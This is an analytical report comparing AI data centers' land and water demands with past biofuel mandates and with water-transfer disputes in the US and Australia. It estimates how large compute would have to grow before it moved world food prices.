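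These numbers are for announced projects, and farming had begun on only about a fifth of them. But people can lose land to a project that fails. Sun Biofuels, a British company, leased about 8,000 hectares in Tanzania's Kisarawe district to grow jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds, and collapsed in 2011. Villagers who had given up the land lost the promised jobs too. Families gathered wood, grazed animals or fetched water on such land, but governments often treated it as empty because its users had no written title. Unlike tenants in Texas who lose a lease, these users had no contract either.

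### What governments did

China was the first to restrict ethanol made from grain. It had started making ethanol from old grain stocks, but in late 2006, as corn prices rose, it stopped approving new grain-based plants and steered the industry toward cassava and sweet sorghum. Existing plants kept running, so the policy limited the damage but did not reverse it. In 2017 the government changed course and planned to put ethanol in gasoline nationwide by 2020, mostly to use up a huge corn stockpile. It shelved the plan once the stockpile had shrunk. In effect, China treated ethanol as a use for surplus grain that it could scale back when there was no surplus.

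In 2009 the European Union set a target of getting 10% of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020, and companies planned to meet it mainly with crops. In 2012 the European Commission proposed capping crop-based fuels at 5%, about the share they already had. Governments and the European Parliament settled on 7% in 2015, which left room to grow. The cap probably prevented an increase but did little to free cropland. A later law phases palm oil, the crop most closely linked to deforestation, out of the targets by 2030. The Parliament has since voted to reject a rule that would have done the same to soy.

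US law lets the EPA waive the biofuel mandate if the mandate would severely harm the economy of a state or region. In 2008 the governor of Texas asked the EPA to halve the mandate on behalf of livestock producers, who were paying more for feed, and the EPA refused. It refused again when several governors requested waivers during the 2012 drought. It estimated that a waiver would lower corn prices by only about 1%, because refiners wanted ethanol for its octane and already had equipment and contracts for it. The EPA did cut the total requirement every year from 2014 to 2022, but mainly because the required advanced fuels weren't available.

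The refusals show a weakness in emergency waivers. By the time a shortage arrives, the industry that the mandate built can outbid other buyers even without the mandate. A waiver would have had more effect in 2007, before the distilleries opened, but nobody had reason to request one then.

Agriculture ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, set up the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011. It publishes figures on harvests, trade and stocks of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, and lets officials confer before they react in panic. Better information addresses one cause of the 2008 food crisis, when governments banned exports partly because they didn't know how much grain their neighbors had. But the system can't stop a country from banning exports, as India did with wheat in 2022 when war in Ukraine raised prices. The ministers didn't adopt a recommendation from ten international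 organizations, including FAO and the World Bank, that the G20 drop biofuel subsidies and mandates.

Some governments have instead increased biofuel use. Brazil raised the ethanol content of its gasoline from 27% to 30% in August 2025, according to *EPA publishes third RFS impact report* (Voegele, 2025).

### The mandate in 2026

The targets that Congress wrote ran out in 2022, and the EPA now sets them. Its rule for 2026 and 2027, published as *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), keeps the 15 billion gallons for conventional biofuel, which is nearly all corn ethanol, even though the agency expects supply to fall short of that. Total requirements are 26.81 billion gallons for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027, according to EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026). (The program counts in ethanol equivalents, so a gallon of a richer fuel such as biodiesel counts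 as more than one.)

Most of the growth is in diesel substitutes, and the EPA expects the extra raw material to be mainly soybean oil, so the pressure the mandate adds is moving from corn to soybeans. The law requires the agency to consider food prices when it sets the volumes, but doesn't specify how much weight to give them. The EPA put a dollar value on fuel costs and energy security but not on food. It estimated that the program would cost consumers about $20 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 (Millard, 2026, *Renewable Fuel Standard puts more pressure on prices at the pump*).

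This year's fight has been over small refineries. In August the EPA excused 29 of them from blending nearly 1.8 billion gallons for 2025, according to Law360's *EPA Grants 29 Small Refiners Renewable Fuel Exemptions*. Farm and ethanol groups objected. The agency had already allowed for some 2025 exemptions when it set the volumes, and in October it proposed adding all of the excess to other companies' obligations, either split equally between 2026 and 2027 or entirely in 2027 (AgWired, *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation*, 2026). The public comment period closed on December 4. Ethanol producers can also claim a federal tax credit for each gallon. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, calls the industry "mature" and objects that it still benefits from overlapping subsidies.

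When the corn harvest shrinks, a fixed biofuel mandate takes a larger share of it. According to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026), USDA cut its forecast of the 2026 corn crop in November to 15.9 billion bushels, about 5% less than it expected from the 2025 crop. Distillers still need about 5.2 billion bushels to make 15 billion gallons of ethanol, so livestock farmers and foreign buyers have to absorb most of the shortfall.

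### Where data centers differ

An ethanol plant that makes 100 million gallons a year takes the corn from about 190,000 acres out of the food and feed market, though distillers return about a third of the grain as feed. Meta's Hyperion campus covers less than 3,000 acres and removes only what those acres would have grown, though it returns nothing to the food supply. Because data centers don't consume crops, any larger effect has to come through water, electricity, fertilizer or the land under power plants.

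Data centers also need far less land for each dollar they spend. Distillers were turning about $20 billion of corn a year into ethanol when Hill (2022) compared the land used to grow it to all the corn land in Iowa and Minnesota. That is roughly 21 million acres, or about a million acres for each billion dollars. A campus as dense as Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1,300 acres for each billion dollars a year it spent on electricity alone, or about 65,000 acres if solar farms supplied all its power. The AI industry could therefore spend many times more than the ethanol industry and still take less cropland.

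The ethanol mandate worries economists because refiners must buy their quota even when corn is expensive. No law requires anyone to build data centers, but developers respond almost as little to the price of farmland because it is such a small part of their costs. The agency in charge of the ethanol mandate can lower it, but no official could reduce demand for compute in a food crisis without new powers, although that demand could fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

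Land that grows corn for ethanol is still farmland. If the distilleries closed, their suppliers could sell the same corn to cattle feeders or exporters, and a government facing a severe shortage could reclaim that grain within weeks. A data center site, like almost all developed land, is unlikely to be farmed again, even after the data center closes.

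## How large compute must grow to move world food prices

If data centers displaced 5% of the world's cropland, staple crop prices should rise by 20% or more, as they did when corn ethanol took a similar share of supply. By 2030, data centers and their power plants could take about 0.1% of cropland, assuming all the land they use would otherwise grow crops.

### What the United Nations University counted

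*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), from the United Nations University's water institute, estimates that the land footprint of the world's data centers will grow from 6,900 square kilometers in 2025 to over 14,500 (3.6 million acres) in 2030. It estimates that their water footprint will grow from 4.5 trillion to 9.3 trillion liters over the same period.

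Aczel and colleagues calculated these footprints by multiplying data centers' electricity use, 448 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 945 in 2030, by world-average footprints per kilowatt-hour. Their totals work out to about 9.9 liters of water and 153 square centimeters of land per kilowatt-hour. The land includes energy infrastructure, reservoirs and fuel extraction, but not the data center campuses. Data centers need 0.6 to 3 acres per megawatt, so campuses would add 260 to 1,300 square kilometers in 2030. If every site used cooling towers, the water total would rise by about a quarter at most.

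AI accounts for only part of data centers' footprint. Aczel and colleagues expect it to use 40% of data centers' electricity in 2030, which corresponds to a footprint of 5,744 square kilometers of land and 3.7 trillion liters of water. The headline of the official press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), nevertheless attributes the water footprint of all data centers to AI. In Milton's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*, Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University objects to blaming AI for the effects of the whole digital infrastructure.

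### Where the method is weak

Scrimgeour (2026) argues in *Is the AI water panic real?* that the water total counts hydropower's water use twice. He points out that a river flows past a dam whether or not anyone wants the power, and the water is still there downstream. But the footprint can't include that flow, because the world average would then be hundreds of liters per kilowatt-hour instead of 9.9. Generating one kilowatt-hour at a 100-meter dam takes about 4,000 liters through the turbine, and dams supply about a seventh of the world's electricity. Footprint studies usually count the water that evaporates from the reservoir. Scrimgeour's conclusion still mostly holds, because an existing reservoir loses the same amount of water no matter who buys the power.

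Using a world average for the water and land needed per kilowatt-hour is a bigger problem. Nearly half of the world's data centers are in the United States, where a kilowatt-hour takes at least 43% less water than the average and a fraction of the land. Accounting for this would cut the water total by about a fifth. Aczel and colleagues show these national differences but don't include them in their world totals.

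Their best-known comparison is that the 2030 water footprint would meet the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, assuming 20 liters a day each. Agriculture withdraws far more, about 940 liters a day per person worldwide, based on figures in *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025). Scrimgeour adds that spare water in a Swedish reservoir can't help a household walking to a well in Africa.

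Kaveh Madani, who directs the institute, told Reuters that AI won't make the world run out of water or electricity, but that badly planned data centers could strain particular places (Stanway).

### If all of it were cropland

If all 14,500 square kilometers came out of average cropland, the world would lose 0.09% of its roughly 16 million square kilometers of cropland. The price formula from the biofuel studies divides the lost share of supply by 0.16, which gives a price increase of 0.6%. With the range of elasticities that Roberts and Schlenker found, the increase would be 0.4% to 0.7%.

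Some cropland is fallow or sown to grass in any given year. FAO's *Land statistics and indicators 2000–2021* counts about 12.7 million square kilometers under crops in 2021, and with that area as the base, the price rise is 0.7%. If the land were lost overnight, before farmers could respond, and grain stores were empty, the rise would be nearly 2%.

Farmers elsewhere would replace about two thirds of the lost harvest, mostly by clearing or plowing up roughly 10,000 square kilometers of new land. By comparison, cropland grew by an average of 35,000 square kilometers a year between 2001 and 2023, and forests shrank by about 50,000 a year, according to FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025).

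Five percent of cropland is 800,000 square kilometers, 55 times the 2030 footprint. At the same land intensity, data centers on that scale would use about 52,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, compared with the 31,779 the whole world used in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Taking 1% of cropland, enough to raise prices by about 6%, would mean using about a third as much electricity as the world used in 2025.

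### How the date moves with the growth rate

A 55-fold increase is 5.8 doublings. Starting from the 2030 footprint, the table shows when data centers would reach three thresholds if their growth never slowed.

| Growth per year | Years to double | 1% of cropland | 5% of cropland | Water equal to 5% of farm withdrawals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2079 | 2112 | 2085 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2055 | 2072 | 2058 |
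| 16% | 4.7 | 2046 | 2057 | 2048 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 2041 | 2048 | 2042 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2036 | 2040 | 2037 |

The 16% row extends the growth that Aczel and colleagues expect between 2025 and 2030. They expect AI's own electricity use to grow about 32% a year over that period. If that rate continued, AI alone would take 5% of cropland by 2048, nine years earlier than in the 16% row.

Data centers' current electricity use is also uncertain. Evans and Nam (2026) report in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that the Energy Institute, a professional body, estimates it at 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 130 in a year. That is far above the figure of 448 that Aczel and colleagues used. At their land intensity, data centers would already have a footprint of about 12,000 square kilometers, and growth at the Energy Institute's rate of 20% a year would bring that footprint to 5%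 of cropland in 2048.

The formula would also overstate a price rise spread over decades, because its elasticities describe how farmers and buyers respond within a year or so. Over 30 years, farmers can clear land, build irrigation and adopt better seed.

### The same test for water

Farms withdraw about 2,755 trillion liters of fresh water a year. Data centers' 2030 water footprint of 9.3 trillion liters equals 0.34% of that. It would have to grow about fifteenfold from there to reach 5%, so water appears to become a problem well before land does.

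Two adjustments narrow the gap. Official withdrawal figures leave out evaporation from storage basins, according to Our World in Data's *Annual freshwater withdrawals, agriculture (% of total freshwater withdrawal)* (2026), while the footprint seems to include it. Irrigated land also grows only roughly 40% of the world's crops, so losing 5% of irrigation water would reduce the harvest by about 2% even if the fields without water grew nothing. To remove 5% of the harvest, data centers would have to take an eighth of all farm water, 37 times their 2030 footprint. They would need to take even more in practice, because many of those fields would still grow something with rain alone.

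### Solar panels, deserts and energy crops

The result depends on how operators get their power. Supplying the whole 2030 load from solar panels on farmland would take 8,300 to 13,500 square kilometers, at 19 to 31 acres for each steady megawatt. That is less than the United Nations University's figure for the world's present mix of power plants.

Bioenergy probably explains much of the difference. Aczel and colleagues estimate that switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72% but multiplies the land footprint by 100 and the water footprint by more than 30. If a good energy crop yields 20 tons of dry matter per hectare each year and a power plant turns 30% of the crop's heat into electricity, a hectare produces about 30 megawatt-hours a year, about one twenty-fifth of what solar panels would produce on the same land.

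| Source of the 945 terawatt-hours | Land (square kilometers) | Share of world cropland | Price rise | Further growth needed to take 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World-average mix | 14,500 | 0.09% | 0.6% | 55 times |
| Solar on farmland | 8,300–13,500 | 0.05–0.08% | 0.3–0.5% | 59–96 times |
| Power plants off farmland, campuses on it | 260–1,300 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% | over 600 times |
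| Energy crops only | 315,000 | 2% | 12% | 2.5 times |

If developers also built the campuses in deserts or on old industrial sites, they would take no cropland. The last row is an extreme case, since nobody plans to run the industry on energy crops, and much of today's bioenergy comes from wood and waste. But data centers that bought a tenth of their power from dedicated crops would take more than twice as much cropland as the whole average-mix footprint. Governments that want to protect food supplies have more reason to worry about data centers buying power from energy crops than about solar farms.

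### If one region supplied the land or water

The world price would rise more if the land came from the best farms. An acre of Iowa corn yields perhaps two to three times as many calories as an average acre of cropland, so losing 14,500 square kilometers of such land would raise prices by 1% to 2%.

That area is about 1% of US cropland. If the United States lost 1% of its corn crop and Americans used as much as before, exports would fall by about 5%. Countries that depend on American corn would have to find other suppliers, even though the world price would barely change.

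In a region that imports food, local farmers would suffer most. The entire 2030 water footprint would equal 8% of farm withdrawals in Northern Africa and 7% in Western Asia, compared with 1% in Southern Asia. Northern Africa already withdraws more fresh water than its rivers and aquifers can sustainably supply. If the region lost part of its harvest, the world price would hardly change, but its governments would need more foreign currency to buy grain, and its farmers would lose income.

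Much smaller amounts of water can cause conflict. Microsoft's data centers at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million liters in 2021, a drought year, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. That is about 3 parts in 100 million of the world's farm withdrawals, but local farmers have opposed the data centers since. Helen Rutter, a hydrogeologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030*, says comparisons with whole populations hide this kind of local effect.

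### What would stop the growth first

Data centers can use up a grid's capacity while their land footprint is still tiny. In Ireland, their share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and the national grid operator stopped approving new connections around Dublin until 2028. At the world-average land use per unit of electricity, generating the roughly 6 terawatt-hours that Irish data centers used in 2023 would need about 100 square kilometers, or 0.2% of Ireland's farmland.

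World electricity generation grew by just over 850 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). If it kept growing by that amount each year and data centers used all of the increase, they would need about 60 years to reach 52,000 terawatt-hours a year. To reach that level by 2057, their use would have to grow 16% a year, adding about 7,200 terawatt-hours in the final year, more than eight times the world's total increase in 2025.

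Solar power could loosen this limit. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) shows world solar generation rising more than tenfold in a decade, to 2,778 terawatt-hours, and doubling roughly every three years. If that continued, solar alone would produce 52,000 terawatt-hours by about 2038. It would be surprising for any industry to keep growing that fast at that size, but the trend shows that electricity supply is not fixed.

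Money looks like a firmer limit. Oracle's Project Jupiter would cost about $66 billion per gigawatt if the promised investment pays for its 2.5 gigawatts. Using 52,000 terawatt-hours a year means a steady load of nearly 6,000 gigawatts, which would cost about $390 trillion at that rate, more than three times the world's annual economic output. Aczel and colleagues cite a projection that global spending on AI will exceed $2.5 trillion in 2026, and at that level $390 trillion would take more than 150 years to spend. Operators would also have to replace the chips every few years, and chip makers would have to expand their output about as much as the load grew.

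These limits could ease together if AI systems and robots became able to build power plants and chip factories cheaply. The argument that compute could outbid food worldwide depends on something like that. Without it, data centers are very unlikely to take enough land to move world food prices by mid-century.

### Could AI grow more food than it displaces?

A 0.09% rise in average yields would make up for compute's 2030 footprint, and US corn yields normally grow that much in about a month. Making up for a loss of 5% of cropland would take a 5.3% rise, or about five years of normal growth.

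There is little evidence so far that AI is speeding up the growth of crop yields. Aczel and colleagues list better yields among AI's benefits but don't estimate their size. US corn yields in 2025 and 2026 look like ordinary weather-driven variation around the earlier trend. Sprayers that use cameras to recognize weeds mainly save herbicide. In 2025 India's government sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. These can help farmers decide when to plant but don't make the crop itself more productive. AI may do more through plant breeding, though a new variety usually takes close to a decade to reach farmers.

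AI could also raise demand for food. Suppose it made the world 10% richer, and people spent enough of the extra income on meat and other food to raise demand for crops by 2%. By the same formula, crop prices would rise by about 12%, about twenty times the effect of the 2030 land footprint. Most people could afford this with their higher incomes, but people whose incomes hadn't grown would pay the higher prices too.

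## How earlier contests over water were settled

Data centers could take water from farms in a single valley long before they affected food prices worldwide. Growing cities have been taking water from farms for over a century, and like data centers, they could outbid growers of any crop. Some farm regions were paid and kept most of their fields, while others lost nearly everything. The rules for transferring the water explain much of the difference.

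### The oldest right comes first

In most of the western United States, the first person to put water to use gets the strongest claim to it. Under this system, called prior appropriation, each water right has a date and an amount. In a dry year the holder of the oldest right takes the full amount before the next holder takes anything. Suppose three users hold rights to 120 units of water from a river that carries only 72 this year:

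| User and date of right | Right | Water received by seniority | Water received if everyone took the same cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm, 1890 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Farm, 1920 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| City, 1970 | 30 | 0 | 18 |

The city gets no water, so it has good reason to buy the 1890 right, which keeps its priority date when sold. Data center developers have the same reason to look for old farm rights, as Project Jupiter did in New Mexico.

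Colorado treats water rights like real estate, and a special water court reviews the sales, according to Deseret News' *Will the West figure out how to share water* (2020). In general the buyer can move only what the crops consumed. If a farm diverts 100 acre-feet and 40 drain back to the river, a city that buys the right gets 60, because farmers downstream rely on the other 40. The court protects those farmers because they hold water rights too, but this protection doesn't extend to people without water rights, such as tractor dealers and farmhands.

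### Crowley County

Crowley County, in southeastern Colorado, gets about 11 inches of rain a year, and its farms depended on a canal from the Arkansas River. *Some Economic Impacts of a Rural-to-Urban Water Transfer* (Taylor, Young and McKean, 1993) reports that, from the 1970s, cities 50 to 100 miles away bought about 85% of the rights that had irrigated 47,000 acres. The county's cultivated land shrank from 50,000 acres to a few thousand, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Sellers kept their land but gave up its water, an arrangement Coloradans call "buy and dry."

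Taylor and colleagues used a model to predict that annual farm returns in the county would fall from $5.5 million to $1.6 million. They also estimated a loss of 125 jobs, out of more than 80,000 in the seven surrounding counties. The state as a whole gained, because crops earned about $21 per acre-foot of water and the water was worth about nine times as much in homes.

The seven-county total makes the loss look small, much as national totals do for data centers. In Colorado Public Radio's *Thirsty Cities, Dry Farms* (2011), a farmer named Tomky recalled more than a thousand farms in Crowley County before the sales and counted 11 afterward. The town of Olney Springs had lost its filling stations, garages and hardware store, leaving only a cafe. The sales were voluntary, but Tomky said many of the sellers had been in debt, so some had little choice.

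CSU REDI's newer *Economic Impacts of Irrigated Acreage Loss in Colorado's Lower Arkansas River Valley* gives a much higher estimate, a loss of $1,400 to $1,600 a year for each acre that goes dry, in five counties that lost more than 120,000 irrigated acres between 1978 and 2022. The drop in farm returns that Taylor and colleagues predicted works out to about $83 an acre. Inflation accounts for some of the gap, but the newer figure is also based on total sales, including those of suppliers and shops, while the older one is based on what farmers had left after most of their costs. The newer method also assumes that businesses never replace lost customers, so it probably overstates the lasting loss.

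Selling also hurt the farmers who stayed. The canal lost 31% of its water before it reached the fields, and a canal leaks nearly as much when it serves fewer farms.

Cities have since made deals that keep more land in crops. Many buy water and lease it back to farmers until the city needs it, according to Water Education Colorado's *Agricultural Use*. The Colorado Sun describes a newer deal in which Aurora leases water and dries up about 4,000 acres only when it is using that water. Colorado Springs is buying up to 15,000 acre-feet in Bent County, but it will help farmers pay for sprinklers that use less water and take the water saved. These deals still depend on the city negotiating on behalf of the farmers' neighbors as well as the farmers.

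### Imperial Valley and San Diego

The Imperial Valley, in California's southeastern desert, has rights to 3.1 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, more than any other user. The Imperial Irrigation District, a public agency with an elected board, manages all of it. A city that wanted some of this water therefore had to make a single deal with the whole valley instead of buying out individual farms.

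In the first bargain, in 1989, the water agency for greater Los Angeles agreed to pay for water conservation in the Imperial Valley. The Imperial Irrigation District cut its diversions from the Colorado River by the amount saved, and the agency took that amount instead. The National Academies' *Water Transfers in the West* (1992) calls this an "easy" case because it displaced no existing users.

In 2003, the Imperial Irrigation District agreed to sell San Diego up to 200,000 acre-feet of water a year, about 6% of its entitlement, for as long as 75 years. San Diego paid almost $148 million in 2022, at $730.10 an acre-foot, while Imperial Valley farmers paid around $20, according to Voice of San Diego's *How Imperial Valley Spends San Diego's Cash for Water* (2023).

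For the first 15 years, the district saved much of the water by paying farmers to leave fields idle. Farmers received $161 million, and at the peak nearly 400 fields covering 34,000 acres were idle, Voice of San Diego reported when the program ended. According to National Geographic, no field could be idle for more than three years in five, because soil that stays dry too long shrinks and buckles.

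Seed sellers, crop dusters and beekeepers lost business without sharing in those payments. The 2003 deal included at least $20 million for such losses but no way to decide who should get it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Details Murky in Water Deal's Mitigation Plans*. Each side's economists then disagreed about whether the valley would lose at all. The dispute went to arbitration and ended in 2007 with a $50 million fund, equal to 0.7% to 1.7% of the $3 billion to $7 billion that San Diego expects to pay over 45 years. About two thirds of the fund went to farm service companies. The rest went to other projects, including $2.5 million for a planned ethanol plant and help reopening a slaughterhouse that now employs over 250 people.

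The valley's farms fared well under the deal. Since 2012 the district has saved water mostly by plugging leaks and irrigating more precisely. Even Ronnie Leimgruber, a farmer who opposed the deal, says it made his farm more productive, though not more profitable.

Much of the water saved this way would otherwise have flowed into the Salton Sea, a salty lake that gets about 85% of its water from Imperial's fields. When the district saved water by idling fields, it sent some of that water to the lake, but it had no such arrangement for the efficiency programs. The lake's surface dropped more than four feet between 2011 and 2018, exposing a dusty bed.

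*Water, Dust, and Environmental Justice* (Abman, Edwards and Hernandez-Cortes, 2023) modeled where the wind would carry dust from each exposed patch and checked the results against air monitors. Each extra hour that a modeled particle spent near a monitor was associated with about 3% more PM10 (particles under 10 micrometers across) and 8% more of the finest particles. Dust over disadvantaged neighborhoods increased after 2011 and changed little elsewhere. Edwards told Inside Climate News that the team had measured dust, not illness, though other studies link the two. The water agencies must pay up to $133 million, in 2003 dollars, for environmental costs. The paper cites research that estimates the harm from the dust at well above what the deal's funds cover.

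The Imperial Irrigation District can now save water without idling a field for a whole year. Growers of alfalfa and grass hay, which survive a dry spell and grow back, stop irrigating for 45 or 60 days and are paid for the water they save. In 2025 this saved 222,384 acre-feet on about 150,500 acres, or about 1.5 acre-feet per acre (Imperial Irrigation District, 2026). The water stays in the Colorado River system instead of going to San Diego.

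### A limit with trading in Australia

Unlike Colorado and Imperial, the states that share Australia's Murray-Darling Basin started by limiting total water use. In 1995 they capped diversions at about the level that the dams, canals and farms of 1993–94 would have used in each year's weather.

The states also separated water rights from land ownership. An irrigator there holds an entitlement, a permanent share of the water in a river system, and each year the state announces how much water the share will yield. If an entitlement is for 1,000 megaliters (811 acre-feet) and the state announces 40%, the irrigator may use 400 megaliters that season or sell them. The irrigator can also sell the entitlement and keep the farm. Everyone with the same class of entitlement takes the same percentage cut, so a newcomer who buys one has the same standing as a family that has irrigated for a century.

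Water trading helped limit farm losses in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin during a long drought in the 2000s. Irrigators there used about two thirds less water in 2007–08 than in 2000–01, but the value of what they grew fell by only about a fifth after inflation. Rice growers could skip a season and sell their water to fruit growers, whose trees would otherwise have died. Dairy farmers sold water too and bought feed. High crop prices and better irrigation also helped keep up the value of production.

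Staple food output held up much less well. Australia's rice harvest fell from about 1.6 million tons to under 20,000, just as world rice prices were spiking. Water trading protected farmers' incomes by moving water to whoever could pay the most for it, and rice buyers abroad did not pay enough to keep it in rice farming. Data centers in such a market would easily outbid the fruit growers.

Irrigators and towns have complained about the system ever since. Once water could be sold, people who had never used their licenses sold them to people who would, so pumping rose toward the legal limit. At first the cap did not cover groundwater or much of the floodwater that farms catch behind banks. Enforcement was poor in the north, where television journalists in 2017 accused cotton growers of taking water illegally. An official review that year found that meters covered at most about half of the river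 water taken there.

Since then the main dispute has been over federal water purchases. A 2012 plan lowered the limit on water use to leave more in the rivers, and the government spent billions of dollars buying entitlements from willing sellers. Small towns objected for the same reason as Crowley County's shopkeepers. In 2021 the national competition regulator concluded that trading had benefited irrigators overall but that brokers worked under too few rules.

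### Arizona's limit on farms

Arizona limited groundwater pumping in 1980, partly because the federal government wanted controls in place before it completed a canal from the Colorado River. The Arizona Legislature's *No new irrigated acreage in active management areas* restricts irrigation around Phoenix, Tucson and other areas with falling water tables to land that was legally irrigated between 1975 and 1980. Developers there must show that new growth has enough water for 100 years. That rule mainly covers land subdivided for houses, so a data center on a single tract can fall outside it.

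The ban on new fields is easy to enforce because inspectors can see green fields from the air. But it limits the number of irrigated acres, not the total amount of water pumped. The law's goal for Phoenix, Tucson and Prescott was "safe yield" by 2025, meaning that people would pump no more water than natural and artificial recharge replaced.

Kathleen Ferris, an architect of Arizona's 1980 Groundwater Management Act, told the Arizona Capitol Times (2025) that the law's conservation requirements had not reduced groundwater use enough. She also wished the law had given the state enough power to reduce pumping by the new chip and AI industries. Morrison Institute (2021) had already judged Arizona's groundwater use unsustainable.

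It is hard to say how much water Arizona's groundwater law saved, because a new canal brought river water to the same farms and cities a few years later. Outside the managed areas, pumping is still "essentially unregulated," according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources, so a farm or factory can move there to avoid strict rules.

### Farmers who limited themselves

In Sheridan County, Kansas, irrigators over a 99-square-mile patch of the Ogallala Aquifer designed their own limit on water use. A 2012 state law lets farmers in a groundwater district propose a plan, which becomes binding when the state's chief engineer approves it. From 2013, each irrigator could use 55 inches of water per acre over five years, about 20% less than before. According to the Kansas Water Office's *Sheridan 6 LEMA Economic Analysis*, they could save water in a wet year for a dry one and temporarily transfer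 allotments within the area. State law requires meters, and fines can reach $1,000 a day.

Lambert, Golden and colleagues (2025), in *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use*, compared wells inside the area with wells up to three miles outside it:

| Five-year period | Inches per acre, Sheridan area | Inches per acre, neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 64 | 58 |
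| 2013–2017 | 43 | 55 |
| 2018–2022 | 45 | 53 |

Sheridan irrigators pumped 24% less than their neighbors in the first five years of the plan and 12% less in the next five, after adjusting for rain, crops and differences between wells. The gap narrowed partly because the neighbors adopted a milder limit in 2018. Sheridan's pumping hardly rose. Pumping costs were $5.48 an acre lower on average, and farmers didn't significantly reduce the area they irrigated.

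The effect on income is less certain. Golden and Liebsch (2018), in *Monitoring the Impacts of Sheridan County 6 Local Enhanced Management Area*, found that corn growers inside the area used 23% less water, lost about 1% of their yield and kept 4.3% more cash than growers outside. Soybean growers inside it had 12.4% less cash. The figures come from a handful of volunteers, and Golden and Liebsch warn that the sample isn't statistically valid. The corn result is still believable, because the last few inches of water on a nearly full field add very little corn but cost as much to pump as the first.

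The limit on pumping in Sheridan was also fairly loose. The farmers together used less than their allotment of 114,000 acre-feet in each five-year period, so a tighter limit might have cost them more. Farm Progress reports an estimate that a 23% cut in pumping would stabilize the aquifer across the wider district. *Farmer driven water conservation policy on the Ogallala aquifer* puts the cut needed at 25% to 30%. The Sheridan farmers came close to that, but most of the Ogallala has no such limit.

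Sheridan's farmers agreed to the plan partly because they all knew the aquifer was failing and expected to be farming above it for decades. Wichita County, Kansas, adopted a similar plan in 2021 and has asked to renew it. A data center company has less reason to save water for 2050, since it can switch to dry cooling if the wells fail. An outside authority would probably have to limit its water use.

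### What data centers would pay under a fixed limit

If a limit covered every user, a data center could get water only by buying someone else's share. These purchases might hurt farms even though they would do no further harm to the aquifer. At San Diego's price, the 136 acre-feet that the median data center withdraws in a year would cost about $99,000, a trivial sum for its owner.

A fixed limit therefore protects the water supply and lets farmers who sell get paid, but it doesn't keep land in crops or help a town that loses its farms. Imperial's fund shows that buyers can afford to compensate people other than the sellers. The parties should decide who qualifies before the water moves, because in Imperial that decision took another four years.

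### Rules for data centers

Most of the rules that governments proposed or adopted in 2025 and 2026 don't limit total water use. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* that as of 2025 no government had created a water permit specifically for data centers. Regulators usually judge each project separately, even when several draw on the same river.

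Disclosure is the most common demand. *We've Been Here Before*, an irrigation-industry commentary at h2otrends, notes that farm water users in much of the West have had to report what they take for generations. The European Union requires data centers to disclose their water use per unit of electricity. Akinade and colleagues list Texas and California as requiring such disclosure, but h2otrends puts Texas among the states with no requirement and California among those still considering one. Some operators have claimed that their water use is a trade secret, and citizens' groups have had to go to court to get basic figures.

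The European measure can also be misleading. A data center that cuts its water use per kilowatt-hour by a third while doubling its electricity use looks more efficient but uses 33% more water. Regulators would need each site's total monthly water use to know whether nearby farms are losing water.

Requiring data centers to use reclaimed water (treated sewage) spares a town's drinking water. Amazon already uses it at 24 data center locations, according to Akinade and colleagues, and h2otrends reports that Santa Clara County in California requires it for large new data centers. But many towns return reclaimed water to a river, where farmers downstream pump it out. Evaporating it in a cooling tower leaves less for those farmers, just as efficient irrigation left less for the Salton Sea. The requirement does least harm on the coast, where treated sewage would otherwise go into the ocean.

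The case for limits is strongest in dry places. Southern Nevada bans evaporative cooling in new developments, and the water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, requires future projects to reduce their peak use. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that withdrawing 14 million liters a day would take 0.05% of the available drought flow in the Missouri River but 104% in Arizona's Salt River. A single national limit would be pointless on the Missouri and far too loose on the Salt River. Compliance with a ban on evaporative cooling is also easy to check, though the ban raises electricity use.

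### Whether replenishment promises deliver

Google has promised that by 2030 it will replenish more water than its sites consume. In Texas it has set up a $10 million water fund and says it has invested in projects on more than 21,000 acres, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Data centers in Texas*. The projects include drip irrigation on 1,400 acres of the High Plains, soil and crop sensors on over 9,000 acres, and the restoration of over 3,000 acres of pine forest in East Texas.

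If those 1,400 acres were getting 15.3 inches of water a year, the average for High Plains corn, and drip lines cut that by a fifth, the drip project would save about 116 million gallons a year, more than twice what the median data center withdraws. But that water stays in the aquifer only if the farmers pump less, and a farmer with more efficient equipment may irrigate more land or grow a crop that needs more water. Lambert and colleagues cite a simulation of the Sheridan area in which better irrigation technology could increase pumping. In Texas, the rule of capture also lets a neighbor pump whatever the farmer leaves.

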